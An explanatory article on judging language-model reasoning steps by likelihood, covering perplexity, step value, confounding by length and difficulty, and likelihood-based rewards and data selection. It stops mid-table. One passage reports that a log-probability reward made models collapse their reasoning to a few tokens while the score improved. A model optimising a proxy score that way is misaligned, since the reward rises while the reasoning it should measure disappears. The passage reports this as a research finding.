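# Judging reasoning steps by likelihood: how length and wording mislead, and how to control for them

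## What it means to score reasoning by likelihood

Scoring reasoning by likelihood means judging a piece of a language model's written reasoning by the probability that a model assigns either to the reasoning itself or to what follows it, such as the final answer. Researchers use these scores to pick training examples, choose between rival answers and find the steps that matter in a long solution. The scores take little compute and need no human grader. But they are easy to misread, because the probability of a text depends on its length and wording as well as on the quality of its reasoning.

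### Tokens, traces and the arithmetic of likelihood

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the text so far and returns a probability for each possible next word. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the book's example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to *all*, 0.33 to *the*, 0.15 to *your* and 0.08 to *that*. To write text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws *all*, the most likely next token is *the*, with a probability of 0.77.

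Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace. Developers encourage it with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding certain outputs. According to *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026), the reward depends on the format of the output and on whether the final answer is correct. This reward doesn't measure the quality of the sentences in the trace, which is one reason researchers want a way to grade them afterwards.

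Researchers usually cut a trace into steps, where a step is a sentence or a paragraph. A trace can have many sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard competition problems, and its traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

To find the probability of a whole step, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. Suppose that the problem is to solve 3x = 12 and the next step reads "So x = 4". The probabilities here are invented:

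| Token | Probability, given all earlier text | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| So | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| x | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| = | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.11 |

The product is 0.09, so the model would write exactly these four tokens about one time in eleven. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the same fact in logarithmic form is −2.41. That sum is the log-likelihood of the step. Its unit is the nat, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and its highest possible value is zero, for a text that the model was certain to produce. In general, for tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ after a context $c$,

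$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

The context belongs to the definition: the same four tokens after a different question would get a different score.

Working in logarithms is practical because a long product of probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook. At an average of −0.41 nats per token, a plausible figure for fluent reasoning, a trace of 4,208 tokens has a log-likelihood of about −1,725. That is a probability of roughly 10⁻⁷⁴⁹, far below what ordinary floating-point arithmetic can represent.

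Every further token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so long texts score lower than short ones almost regardless of what they contain. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens. The result is the per-token log-likelihood, which for the example is −2.41 / 4, or −0.60. Perplexity presents the same quantity on another scale. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page from the company that hosts much of the field's open software, defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood:

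$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\log P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c)\right).$$

Here the perplexity is about 1.8. Perplexity can be read as an effective number of choices: a model that gave equal probability to three colours at every position would have a perplexity of exactly 3. Perplexity rises whenever the per-token log-likelihood falls, so ranking traces from best to worst by either measure gives the same order. Both depend on how the model splits text into tokens, so figures from models with different vocabularies are not comparable.

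The textbook use of perplexity is to compare two models by which gives the same test text the higher probability. Because the text is the same, its length and style cannot favour either model. Scoring reasoning by likelihood instead keeps the model fixed and compares different texts, so every difference between the texts affects the score. Even for comparing models, Jurafsky and Martin warn that better perplexity does not guarantee better performance on a task, and they advise testing the models on the task itself.

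### Step value

What would an evaluator like to know about a step? One natural answer is whether it helped. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, make this precise as a change in the chance of reaching a correct answer, measured before and after the step. This is the step value:

$$\text{step value}=P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{with the step})-P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{without it}).$$

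In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the "advantage". The subtraction can change which steps a search keeps. In one of the paper's examples, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising partial solution, while another raises it by 0.20 from a worse one. A search that keeps the partial solutions that now look most likely to succeed will keep the harmful step and discard the helpful one.

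The definition is counterfactual, since it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and that alternative must be defined carefully. Setlur and colleagues use the chance of success just before the step, averaged over everything the model might write next. If the model nearly always writes the step, that average already includes it, and even an indispensable step scores near zero. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this problem by generating 100 completions with a given sentence in place and 100 from the point just before it, then keeping from the second group only those where the replacement sentence means something different. Even so, *Thought Branches* (2025) found that models often regenerate a removed idea later, so deleting a sentence doesn't guarantee that its content is gone.

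A step's value also depends on which model finishes the solution. A very capable model may succeed from almost any starting point, so, as Setlur and colleagues note, a useful step and one that makes no progress both get a value close to zero. The same happens with a very weak model, because it fails from every starting point.

Likelihood measures how expected a step is, which can differ greatly from how much the step helps reach the correct answer. One problem that Bogdan and colleagues studied asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits, while the other four digits need four each. The natural mistake is to count four bits for all five digits and get 20. In the trace they examined, the model first chose 20, and the share of completions that ended correctly fell from the sixth sentence to the twelfth.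 The thirteenth sentence then began a roundabout method, converting the number to decimal (419,430) and from there to binary, and the share rose sharply.

Suppose two such steps are each twelve tokens long, so that length plays no part. The 20-bit step follows smoothly from the text before it and averages, say, −0.3 nats per token, or −3.6 in total. The detour opens with "Wait". *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prints a real step in which that opening word has a log-probability of −6.32, or a probability of about 0.002. If the other eleven tokens average −0.5, the detour totals −11.8, which makes the wrong step some 3,700 times as probable as the right one. Suppose also that the chance of a correct answer is 0.5 beforehand, 0.3 after the first step and 0.9 after the second. The step values are then −0.2 and +0.4. Likelihood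 ranks the two steps in the wrong order, and dividing by length would not help because the lengths are equal.

Apart from the −6.32, those likelihoods and chances are made up, and real cases may differ. Correct steps are often probable too, but a mistake that comes naturally is, almost by definition, probable text.

### Why researchers use likelihood anyway

The trouble with step value is the price. Nobody can read the chance of success off a partial trace, so researchers estimate it by sampling. As *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes the standard method, one generates a number of continuations from the same point, counts how many reach the correct answer and divides. With few continuations the ratio is noisy, and repeating the procedure could easily give a different one. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026) states a bound on the error: with $m$ continuations scored between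 0 and 1, the estimate lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2m}}$$

of the truth with probability at least $1-\eta$. At 95% confidence ($\eta = 0.05$), eight continuations guarantee an accuracy of only ±0.48, and a hundred guarantee ±0.14. The bound covers the worst case and typical errors are smaller. Still, to guarantee ±0.05 takes more than 700 continuations, and a step value needs two such estimates.

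Sampling a hundred continuations from each sentence of a 144-sentence trace produces 14,400 completions. If these average half the length of the original trace, analysing one answer to one question takes about 30 million generated tokens.

Computing the likelihood of a text takes a single forward pass, meaning one run of the text through the network. Generation is slow because the network must produce tokens one at a time. When the text already exists, the network can process all its positions together and return every token's probability at once. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) scores each step by how much it raises the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to some wrong ones. This method took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than sampling eight continuations.

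Lee and colleagues used each set of labels to train a process reward model, a second model that grades steps. On PRMBench, a test of such graders, the model trained on likelihood labels scored 58.8 and the one trained on sampling labels scored 38.8. This is a good result for likelihood, but estimates from eight continuations are noisy, given the error bound above. The result shows that a likelihood score can beat a noisy estimate of step value, but not that it measures step value.

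Any score built from token probabilities that stands in for the quality of reasoning is a likelihood proxy. Such proxies have four main uses:

- **Selecting training data.** Wang and colleagues describe methods that keep the traces with the highest per-token log-likelihood, on the theory that these suit the model in training best (they also show that the methods favour traces with long steps).
- **Choosing among sampled answers.** When a model has answered the same question several times, an evaluator can prefer the response with the highest log-likelihood, one of the signals of correctness that *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tests.
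- **Training rewards.** *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) combines a model's confidence partway through a trace with the correctness of its intermediate answer, and uses the result as a step score in reinforcement learning.
- **Scoring steps.** The method of Lee and colleagues is an example, and the grader trained on its scores can then pick between complete solutions.

### Confounding

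Researchers usually defend a proxy by showing that it correlates with correct answers. This argument can fail because of confounding, where a third factor influences both quantities and makes them move together even if neither affects the other.

Difficulty is the standard example. Suppose a model spends 1,000 tokens on each easy problem in a test and gets 90% of them right, but spends 5,000 tokens on each hard problem and gets 40% right. Suppose also that length has no effect on accuracy within each group. When the results are pooled, long traces fail far more often than short ones, because hard problems cause both the length and the errors. Writing less would not make the model more accurate, though someone who saw only the pooled results might conclude that it would.

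This pattern appears in real data. On a set of 500 mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that responses were longer for harder problems. On all three datasets it examined, wrong answers tended to come with longer traces. Ballon and colleagues cut traces off at various points, fed the partial traces back to the model and forced an answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no trace, depending on the model, to 49–73% with the full trace. Although seeing more of a given trace helped, shorter traces were associated with higher accuracy when different traces were compared. They suggest that models write at length when they are struggling, but note that they could not control for difficulty in that comparison.

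Difficulty doesn't fully explain why longer answers are more often wrong, because the pattern also appears among answers to the same question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 traces per question from ten models, and for most of the models the shorter traces were more accurate. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared right and wrong responses to the same problems and found that the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens in one small model and 5,910 in another. The raw correlation between length and error therefore combines at least two effects, one from differences in difficulty between questions and one that remains among answers to the same question, and its size is a poor measure of either.

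The log-likelihood of a trace falls as the trace grows, so a summed log-likelihood could look like an excellent judge of reasoning even if it only counted tokens. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, length alone separated right from wrong answers to competition mathematics with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 across eight models. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is guessing.) That success might not carry over to other problems, since *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that the link between trace length and problem complexity vanishes on problems that differ enough in structure from the training data. But sequence log-probability probably measures more than length. When the first paper tested its signals in a new domain, length's performance declined the most in six of the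 eight models, while sequence log-probability's improved in six of the eight.

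## Choosing which likelihood to measure

When estimating the chance of a correct answer by sampling is impractical, an evaluator has to use another probability as a proxy. This can be the probability of the step itself, of the reasoning that follows it, or of the reference answer (the answer already known to be correct). These three probabilities can rank the same steps differently.

Suppose a question asks for the area of a circle with a diameter of 10 cm. The answer is 25π, but a weak model often forgets to halve the diameter and answers 100π. In the formulas below, $q$ is the question, $s_1,\dots,s_k$ are the steps of the trace, $a$ is the reference answer, and $|x|$ is the number of tokens in $x$.

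### Three texts to score

The step likelihood is the per-token log-likelihood of the step, given everything before it:

$$\frac{1}{|s_i|}\log P(s_i\mid q,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

The likelihood of the step itself measures how expected the step is, and computing it takes only the trace and one forward pass. As with the binary digits earlier, it can rank a predictable step above a useful one. Solving the circle problem depends on the step "The radius is half of that, 5 cm", but the forgetful model gives it a lower probability than a stock opening such as "Let me work through this step by step".

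*Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) encountered this problem when it tried to clean up traces by deleting steps with extreme perplexity. When the unwanted steps were redundant but harmless, deleting the steps with the lowest perplexity worked fairly well. When they were logically out of place, deleting those with the highest perplexity worked slightly better. So an evaluator would have to know what was wrong with a trace before knowing whether low or high perplexity indicated a bad step.

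The continuation likelihood scores the later reasoning instead. If $r$ is everything in the trace after step $i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{|r|}\log P(r\mid q,s_1,\dots,s_i),$$

and researchers usually compare it with the same quantity after removing the step. This takes a finished trace and two forward passes, but no reference answer. It measures how much the later text leans on the step. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses the idea to trace an answer back to its sources: it masks sentences one at a time, finds the one whose loss most raises the perplexity of the answer, then looks for the sentence that matters most to that one, and so on. *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the score with human judgement. It sorted deletions by hand into three classes according to how badly they hurt the coherence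 of the trace, and the rise in perplexity was generally larger where the damage was worse.

But a trace can be coherent and wrong. Suppose the model writes "The area is π times the radius squared. The radius is 10 cm. So the area is 100π," when 10 cm is actually the diameter. If we remove the first sentence, the conclusion stays probable, because the model can use the formula without seeing it stated. If we instead remove the false sentence about the radius, the conclusion becomes less probable, because the model sometimes halves the diameter correctly. The continuation likelihood therefore ranks the false sentence above the true one. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Giving Credit Where It's Due* that an incorrect step can support all of the reasoning after it.

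Their own method includes a score that depends on which answer is right. This is the answer likelihood, and a step's score is the change it produces:

$$L_i=\frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a\mid q,s_1,\dots,s_i),\qquad \Delta_i=L_i-L_{i-1}.$$

Answer likelihood requires a reference answer, one forward pass for each point where the evaluator cuts the trace, and usually an answer prompt to make the model respond there. Of the three likelihoods, it comes closest to step value, but it gives too little credit to steps that help only later. For example, "First find the radius" barely changes the model's immediate answer, though a model allowed to continue would now probably halve the diameter. "It's probably 25π or 100π" contributes no reasoning but immediately raises the probability of the correct answer, 25π, so it scores higher than the plan to find the radius.

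Bogdan and colleagues object to forced early answers on similar grounds. If a model always performs some necessary calculation late in the trace, every sentence before it looks useless. *LIMOPro* (2025) avoids this problem by deleting one step, keeping the later ones, and comparing the answer's perplexity with and without the deleted step. But later steps often repeat what the deleted one established. If the last step already states the answer, deleting almost any other step will barely change the perplexity.

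### Counting correct completions

The reference measure that takes more compute is the sampling estimate of step value. It is the share of completions sampled from just after the step that are correct, minus the same share for completions sampled from just before it.

Suppose 8 of 20 completions are correct before the step and 14 of 20 after it. The estimated step value is 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

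$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{20}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{20}}=0.15.$$

The approximate 95% interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or from 0.01 to 0.59. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of 0.11. On this evidence, the step could have had a large effect on the solution or none.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give a formula for planning such a measurement. With $n$ completions on each side and a success rate near $p$, the smallest true change that a standard test will detect four times out of five is about

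$$(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p=0.5$, 20 completions on each side of the comparison can reliably detect a change only if it is at least 0.44. With 50, the minimum is 0.28, and detecting a change of 0.10 takes about 392.

The direction of a change is easier to get right than its size. *ForkGRPO* (2026) compared small samples with 32 completions on grade-school arithmetic, using language models that generate text by diffusion instead of one token at a time. The sign of the change matched that of the larger sample in 74.4% of cases with two completions per point and 92.3% with eight. However, the small samples were drawn from the same 32 completions, so agreement looks better than it would against fresh ones. The reported error also falls by about two thirds between four and eight completions, while sampling theory predicts a fall of about one third.

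Du and colleagues pool completions across steps to get more information from each one. If the chance of success is flat over 25 steps, then 50 completions at each step give 1,250 samples for estimating it. Their method looks for places where the chance of success shifts, and keeps a shift only if it very probably exceeds 0.10 and belongs to one identifiable step. To check the results, they split the completions into halves and repeated the analysis. Between 97% and 99% of the steps found in one half replicated in the other, compared with 10–36% when each step was tested separately. The method assumes that success rates move in jumps, but 11–15% of the stretches it treated as flat showed a trend, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

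Steps that pass this test are rare, making up 1.8% of the total in a 1.7-billion-parameter model with its long reasoning mode switched off. They can also be hard to spot by reading. In one geometry trace, the model twice suggested that it might have made an error. The first remark didn't change its chance of reaching its correct final answer. The second led it to a sign error in the coordinates of a point and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

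### How often reasoning lowers the chance of success

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, applied this kind of count to whole traces. (CoT is chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) They define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model, continuing from there, reaches the correct answer. The value of a step is the difference between the potentials before and after it. They estimated each potential from 128 completions, and capped the partial trace and its completion at a combined 32,000 tokens.

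Their main data came from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems with whole-number answers. They sampled 128 responses per problem from each of six models, kept the correct ones, and dropped problems that a model always solved. They then cut each trace into 20 chunks and tracked the potential from chunk to chunk.

| Model | A chunk adds at least 40 points | Potential drops at least 30 points | No chunk loses more than 10 points |
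|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 9.5% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 33% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 18% | 36% |

In the last column, 55–85% of *correct* traces contained at least one chunk that lowered the model's estimated chance of success by more than ten points. Some of that is noise. With 128 completions per point, the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of up to 6 points, and a trace whose true potential stayed at 50% throughout would show a false ten-point drop about two times in three. False drops are much less likely on curves near 0% or 100%. Drops of 30 points are too large for sampling error to explain, so the middle column is more reliable. In that column, between 5% and 41% of correct traces contained a stretch that seriously reduced the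 model's chance of success.

The harmful stretch need not contain a mistake. In one trace, the model applied a standard inequality to a minimisation problem. The inequality was valid but gave too loose a bound, and most completions from that point went wrong. This trace recovered when the model found a symmetry in the problem. In some other traces, the potential stayed near zero until the end, when the model guessed correctly. Depending on the model, up to 20% of correct traces had a potential below 5% just before the end.

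A rise in potential over correct traces is weaker evidence than it looks. Let $f$ be the potential at some point, and let $p_1(w)$ and $p_0(w)$ be the probabilities of the next token $w$ among completions that will succeed and fail. By Bayes' rule, the potential after that token is

$$f'=\frac{f\,p_1(w)}{f\,p_1(w)+(1-f)\,p_0(w)}.$$

The denominator is the overall probability of the token, so averaging $f'$ over everything the model might write gives exactly $f$, and the average value of a model's own steps is zero. Averaging over successful completions alone gives at least $f$, as Bachmann and colleagues prove, because selecting successful traces favours tokens that lead to success. The average curve for correct traces therefore cannot fall, however good or bad the model is. The same selection affects *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), which found that success rates in a small reasoning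 model typically climbed towards 1 along successful traces. Its finding about self-corrections is more informative because it runs against this selection effect. Most corrections changed the success rate only slightly, a few raised it a lot, and some lowered it.

### Checking cheap scores against the count

*ExTra* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, directly compares the proxies with this reference measure. It took 600 partial traces by a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 22 hard mathematics problems, sampled 16 completions of each trace, and correlated the share of correct answers with 21 scores that take little compute. The correlations below compare partial traces of the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot produce them.

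| Score | Rank correlation with share correct |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the partial trace | 0.000 |
| Log-probability of the reference answer | +0.058 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.229 |

Mean token entropy is the model's average uncertainty about its next token, and it did best although it uses no reference answer. Some of its lead may be luck because it was the best of 21 candidates, but its p-value of 0.002 stays just below 0.05 when multiplied by 21. Sixteen completions give a noisy measurement, which weakens every correlation in the table, but the noise did not hide the effect of entropy. The weak result for the reference answer is harder to reconcile with the good step labels that Lee and colleagues got from answer likelihood. One difference is that their score also subtracts the likelihood of some wrong answers. Another is that *ExTra* measures how promising a partial trace is rather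 than how much the last step improved it.

*EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) compares entire probability distributions instead of scoring a text. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over all the tokens in a step, which gives one distribution $\bar p_i$ per step. It then computes how far each distribution lies from the next, $D(\bar p_i\,\|\,\bar p_{i+1})$, or from that of the final step. Using these distances, the best classifier separated right from wrong solutions to a set of 500 mathematics problems with an F1 score of 0.88 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). On medical questions the best scores were only 0.63–0.70.

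The paper describes its method as needing no training labels, but the classifiers learn from solutions marked correct or incorrect. Length may also help the classifiers, because one that receives a set of numbers per step can detect the number of steps, and one model's accuracy on the same mathematics problems fell from 60% on short solutions to 31% on long ones. A large distance between steps does not necessarily mean bad reasoning, since a switch from prose to algebra would also change which tokens are likely.

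### Training on the probability of the reference answer

Developers also use answer likelihood as a reward. The usual reward for a correct answer is a yes-or-no signal, and it requires an answer that a program can check. *GeneralThinker* (2026) replaces the model's answer with the reference answer and uses its log-likelihood as a finer-grained reward. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several such rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. With $z$ as the whole trace and $z_1,\dots,z_G$ as a group of traces for the same question, the rewards are:

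| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability | $P(a\mid q,z)$ |
| Average probability | $\frac{1}{\lvert a\rvert}\sum_t P(a_t\mid q,z,a_{<t})$ |
| Log-probability | $\log P(a\mid q,z)$ |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{\lvert a\rvert}\log P(a\mid q,z)$ |
| Group log-probability (JEPO) | $\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_j P(a\mid q,z_j)$ |

Taking the logarithm changes which improvements are rewarded most. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 0.09 to the probability reward and 2.3 to the log-probability reward. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.90 adds more to the probability reward (0.40) but less to the log-probability reward (0.59).

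For mathematics problems with short answers, the choice of reward made little difference to accuracy when the model always took its most likely next token. Qwen scored 55.9% on the MATH benchmark after ordinary reinforcement learning and between 56.1% and 57.4% with the first four rewards in the table, averaged over two training runs. The group version, tested separately with smaller groups, did about as well. When the model drew tokens at random according to its probabilities, the log-probability reward did much worse than ordinary training, at 44.2% against 55.4%. But it gave the reference answers a much lower perplexity, 1.55 against 8.25.

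The rewards differed more clearly on long answers. A 200-token proof at −1.1 nats per token has a log-probability of −220, which is usable as a reward, but its probability is about 10⁻⁹⁶. With rewards that small, the models learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward. The log-probability reward matched supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to give the reference answer without reasoning first. For Llama, both reached a perplexity of 3.04.

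They matched because the reasoning had disappeared. On proofs, the log-probability reward shortened Llama's traces from 474 tokens to 9 and Qwen's from 226 to 5, the length of the formatting alone. The average-probability reward shortened them almost as much. On short-answer mathematics, traces under the log-probability reward also shrank at first but then recovered, and Qwen's ended up longer than they started. The proof results are a warning for evaluators because the score improved while the reasoning it was supposed to measure disappeared.

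Kwiatkowski and colleagues can explain how the shrinking starts. They sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions from the untrained model and found that, within a question, longer traces tended to go with a lower log-probability for the right answer. On the proofs, the correlation became slightly positive when they pooled all the questions. But the training method compares traces of the same question, so the negative within-question correlation pushes the model towards shorter traces.

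They have no full explanation for why the traces never recover on long answers. Penalising short traces, or tying the model more closely to its original version, kept the reasoning but made the reference answers less likely. They also tried training the model beforehand to produce answers after a trace, but it ended up with 100–200 tokens of reasoning and no advantage over supervised fine-tuning. One hypothesis is that long traces take longer to train because it is harder to work out which tokens helped. But this doesn't explain why the probability reward produced no dip on short-answer problems, and if it were right, the penalty on short traces should have helped. They also suggest that a long answer gives the model room to reason internally as it writes, but they leave this to future work. Compute may matter too, since earlier work with the group reward trained for about ten times as long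 and eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers.

### Confidence, and models that hide their probabilities

Answer likelihood requires a reference answer. Without one, an evaluator can substitute the model's own answer, but the result then measures the model's confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. Bachmann and colleagues repeated their analysis by counting completions that agreed with the trace's own final answer, whether or not it was correct. Correct answers were not consistently more stable than wrong ones, and models sometimes settled on a wrong answer very early.

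More often, the model commits to a wrong answer gradually. Among the wrong answers Du and colleagues studied from a small model in its long reasoning mode, 12% were already likely at the first step and 59% became likely gradually. To an evaluator tracking confidence, that gradual rise would look like steady progress. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured the average gap between a confidence score and actual accuracy over 300 traces. The gap was 0.186 at the start and 0.218 three steps later, when 241 traces were still running, so further reasoning did not make the score better calibrated.

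The training reward also affects a model's confidence. Lowering the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces a probability reward by less than 0.01, but reduces a log-probability reward by 4.6 nats. Two models with equal accuracy can therefore differ widely in how confident they are in their wrong answers.

All of these scores require access that closed models often don't provide. Freja and colleagues write that they restricted their work to open models because systems such as GPT-4 and Gemini return only text. Probabilities for generated tokens alone wouldn't be enough for continuation likelihood or answer likelihood, which need the probability of text that the evaluator supplies. Resampling doesn't need probabilities, but the evaluator must be able to see the full trace and make the model continue from the middle of it.

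One workaround is to score a closed model's trace with an open model, if the trace is available, but the result then describes the open model. Du and colleagues warn that a partial trace may not be equally useful to a different model. Still, Bachmann and colleagues found that the first 20% of a stronger model's trace could help a weaker model solve problems it had previously failed, even when the two came from different developers.

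## How summing and averaging over tokens distort the score

Summing a text's token log-probabilities gives long texts lower scores, so evaluators usually divide the sum by the number of tokens. But the resulting mean can favor long texts instead.

Suppose the first token of every step scores −6.5 nats and every later token scores −0.3. The steps then differ only in length, so a fair score would be the same for all of them.

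| Step | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | −8.6 | −1.08 |
| 60 tokens | −24.2 | −0.40 |

The sum puts the short step first and the mean puts the long step first. For a step of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{sum}=-6.2-0.3n,\qquad \text{mean}=-0.3-\frac{6.2}{n}.$$

As the step grows, the mean climbs towards −0.3, because more tokens share the cost of the first one.

One compromise is to divide the sum by $n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 (the sum) and 1 (the mean). *LBR* (2026) examines this for recommender systems in which a language model scores the names of items. The sum favours items with short names, which could push sellers towards unnaturally short titles. But the recommendations were often best with $\alpha$ close to 0, where much of the bias remained. Also, no single exponent is fair to every length. In the example above, an exponent of about 0.51 gives both steps a score of roughly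 −3.0, but a 20-token step then scores −2.6 and beats them both.

Both biases appear in real outputs. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) scored translations, summaries and arithmetic solutions from the open model Llama 3.1 8B. As outputs got longer, the model looked less confident by total probability but more confident by perplexity. Translation quality barely depended on length, so for translation these trends are almost entirely bias. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy fell with length, so a score that also falls with length is partly right there.

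The mean also rises because tokens become more predictable as a text goes on, partly because later text can repeat earlier text. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth. That rate can't continue indefinitely, since a log-probability can't exceed zero. In the same paper, the opening tokens of a whole response were unusually probable because many responses start with a stock phrase. The improbable first token in the example, by contrast, starts a step inside a trace.

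### Choosing training data by likelihood

The bias of the mean matters in distillation, where developers train a small "student" model on traces written by larger "teachers". They often have several correct traces for each problem and must pick one. GRAPE picks the trace with the highest per-token log-likelihood under the student. A related method, in *From Weeks to Hours* (November 2026), picks the teacher whose traces have the lowest average loss (negative log-likelihood) on their early tokens under the student before it is trained.

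Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal is in the Steps*, found that the GRAPE rule works when all the traces come from one teacher. They divided each teacher's traces into thirds by likelihood and trained a student on each third. With QwQ-32B as the teacher, average accuracy on mathematics tests was 32.0% for the lowest third, 34.9% for the middle and 38.2% for the highest. The student scored 35.3% before training, so only the highest third improved its accuracy.

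The rule failed with several teachers. Among the three tested, Qwen3-32B's traces had the highest likelihood but produced the worst students. Just and colleagues attribute this to averaging. A long trace contains many stock words, such as "Okay" and "So", that are almost certain in context. A token with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the sum but adds one to the count, so it pulls the mean towards zero. Adding eight tokens at −0.05 to the 8-token step above raises its mean from −1.08 to −0.56 without improving the reasoning.

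Their alternative, Local LP (for local log-probability), scores each step separately and then averages over the $p$ steps:

$$\text{Local LP}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{|s_i|}\log P(s_i\mid q,s_{i-k},\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

Local LP scores each step with only the question and the $k$ preceding steps as context. Every step carries equal weight, regardless of length. Just and colleagues picked one correct trace per problem from the three teachers' pooled traces and trained a 32-billion-parameter student on them. The student averaged 72.6% when trained on the traces with the highest Local LP, 62.3% with the lowest Local LP, 63.2% with the highest ordinary mean and 65.1% with random picks.

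But weighting steps equally doesn't remove the original bias within each step. A trace made of the 8-token and 60-token steps from the table has an ordinary mean of −0.48 but a Local LP of −0.74, because Local LP gives the short step as much weight as the long one. If first tokens are improbable, Local LP penalises short steps more heavily than the ordinary mean does.

A larger study found that likelihood is a mediocre guide either way. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five students on traces from each of 11 teachers. The absolute rank correlation with accuracy after training was 0.49 for the ordinary mean, 0.51 for a local version, and 0.53 for average trace length, which takes no model to compute. Choosing the highest-likelihood trace for each problem from 33 candidates beat choosing one at random by about 1 point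 on average across the five students, but did slightly worse for one of them.

Teachers whose traces were very probable or very improbable under the student tended to do poorly. Yang and colleagues argue that a very probable trace teaches the student little, and a very improbable one is too unfamiliar for the student to learn from. Their score divides the sum of the tokens' ranks (1 for the student's most probable token, 2 for the next, and so on) by the sum of their negative log-probabilities. A trace scores well when its tokens are improbable but still near the top of the student's ranking. This score correlated at 0.86 with accuracy, and selecting by it beat random choice by about 7 points.

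### Step length confounding

Wang and colleagues traced the failure of these selection rules to the length of the steps. For each of the 800 mathematics problems in LIMO-v2, they collected five responses from each of four models: QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-120b and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They computed the probabilities with a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and used each selection rule to keep five of the 20 responses to each problem.

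The rules were highest mean log-likelihood (equivalently, lowest perplexity), highest Local LP and lowest mean entropy. All three favored responses with long steps. Steps in the rejected responses averaged about 30 tokens. The bias appeared whether Wang and colleagues split the text at full stops, at blank lines or with a standard sentence splitter, though it was clearest with full stops. It also appeared on a second dataset of 10,000 problems, with two other models scoring the responses.

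Their explanation is the one built into the worked example. The start of a step is a fork where the reasoning could go several ways, so no single opening word is very probable, and a long step dilutes the cost. They illustrate it with real steps. The last column here follows from the others:

| Step | Tokens | First token | Mean | Mean without first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "But again, only some cases are covered." | 8 | −6.69 | −2.15 | −1.51 |
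| "But again, the problem is asking for…" | 67 | −5.48 | −0.41 | −0.33 |
| "Wait, but if θ = 120…" | 13 | −6.32 | −1.86 | −1.49 |
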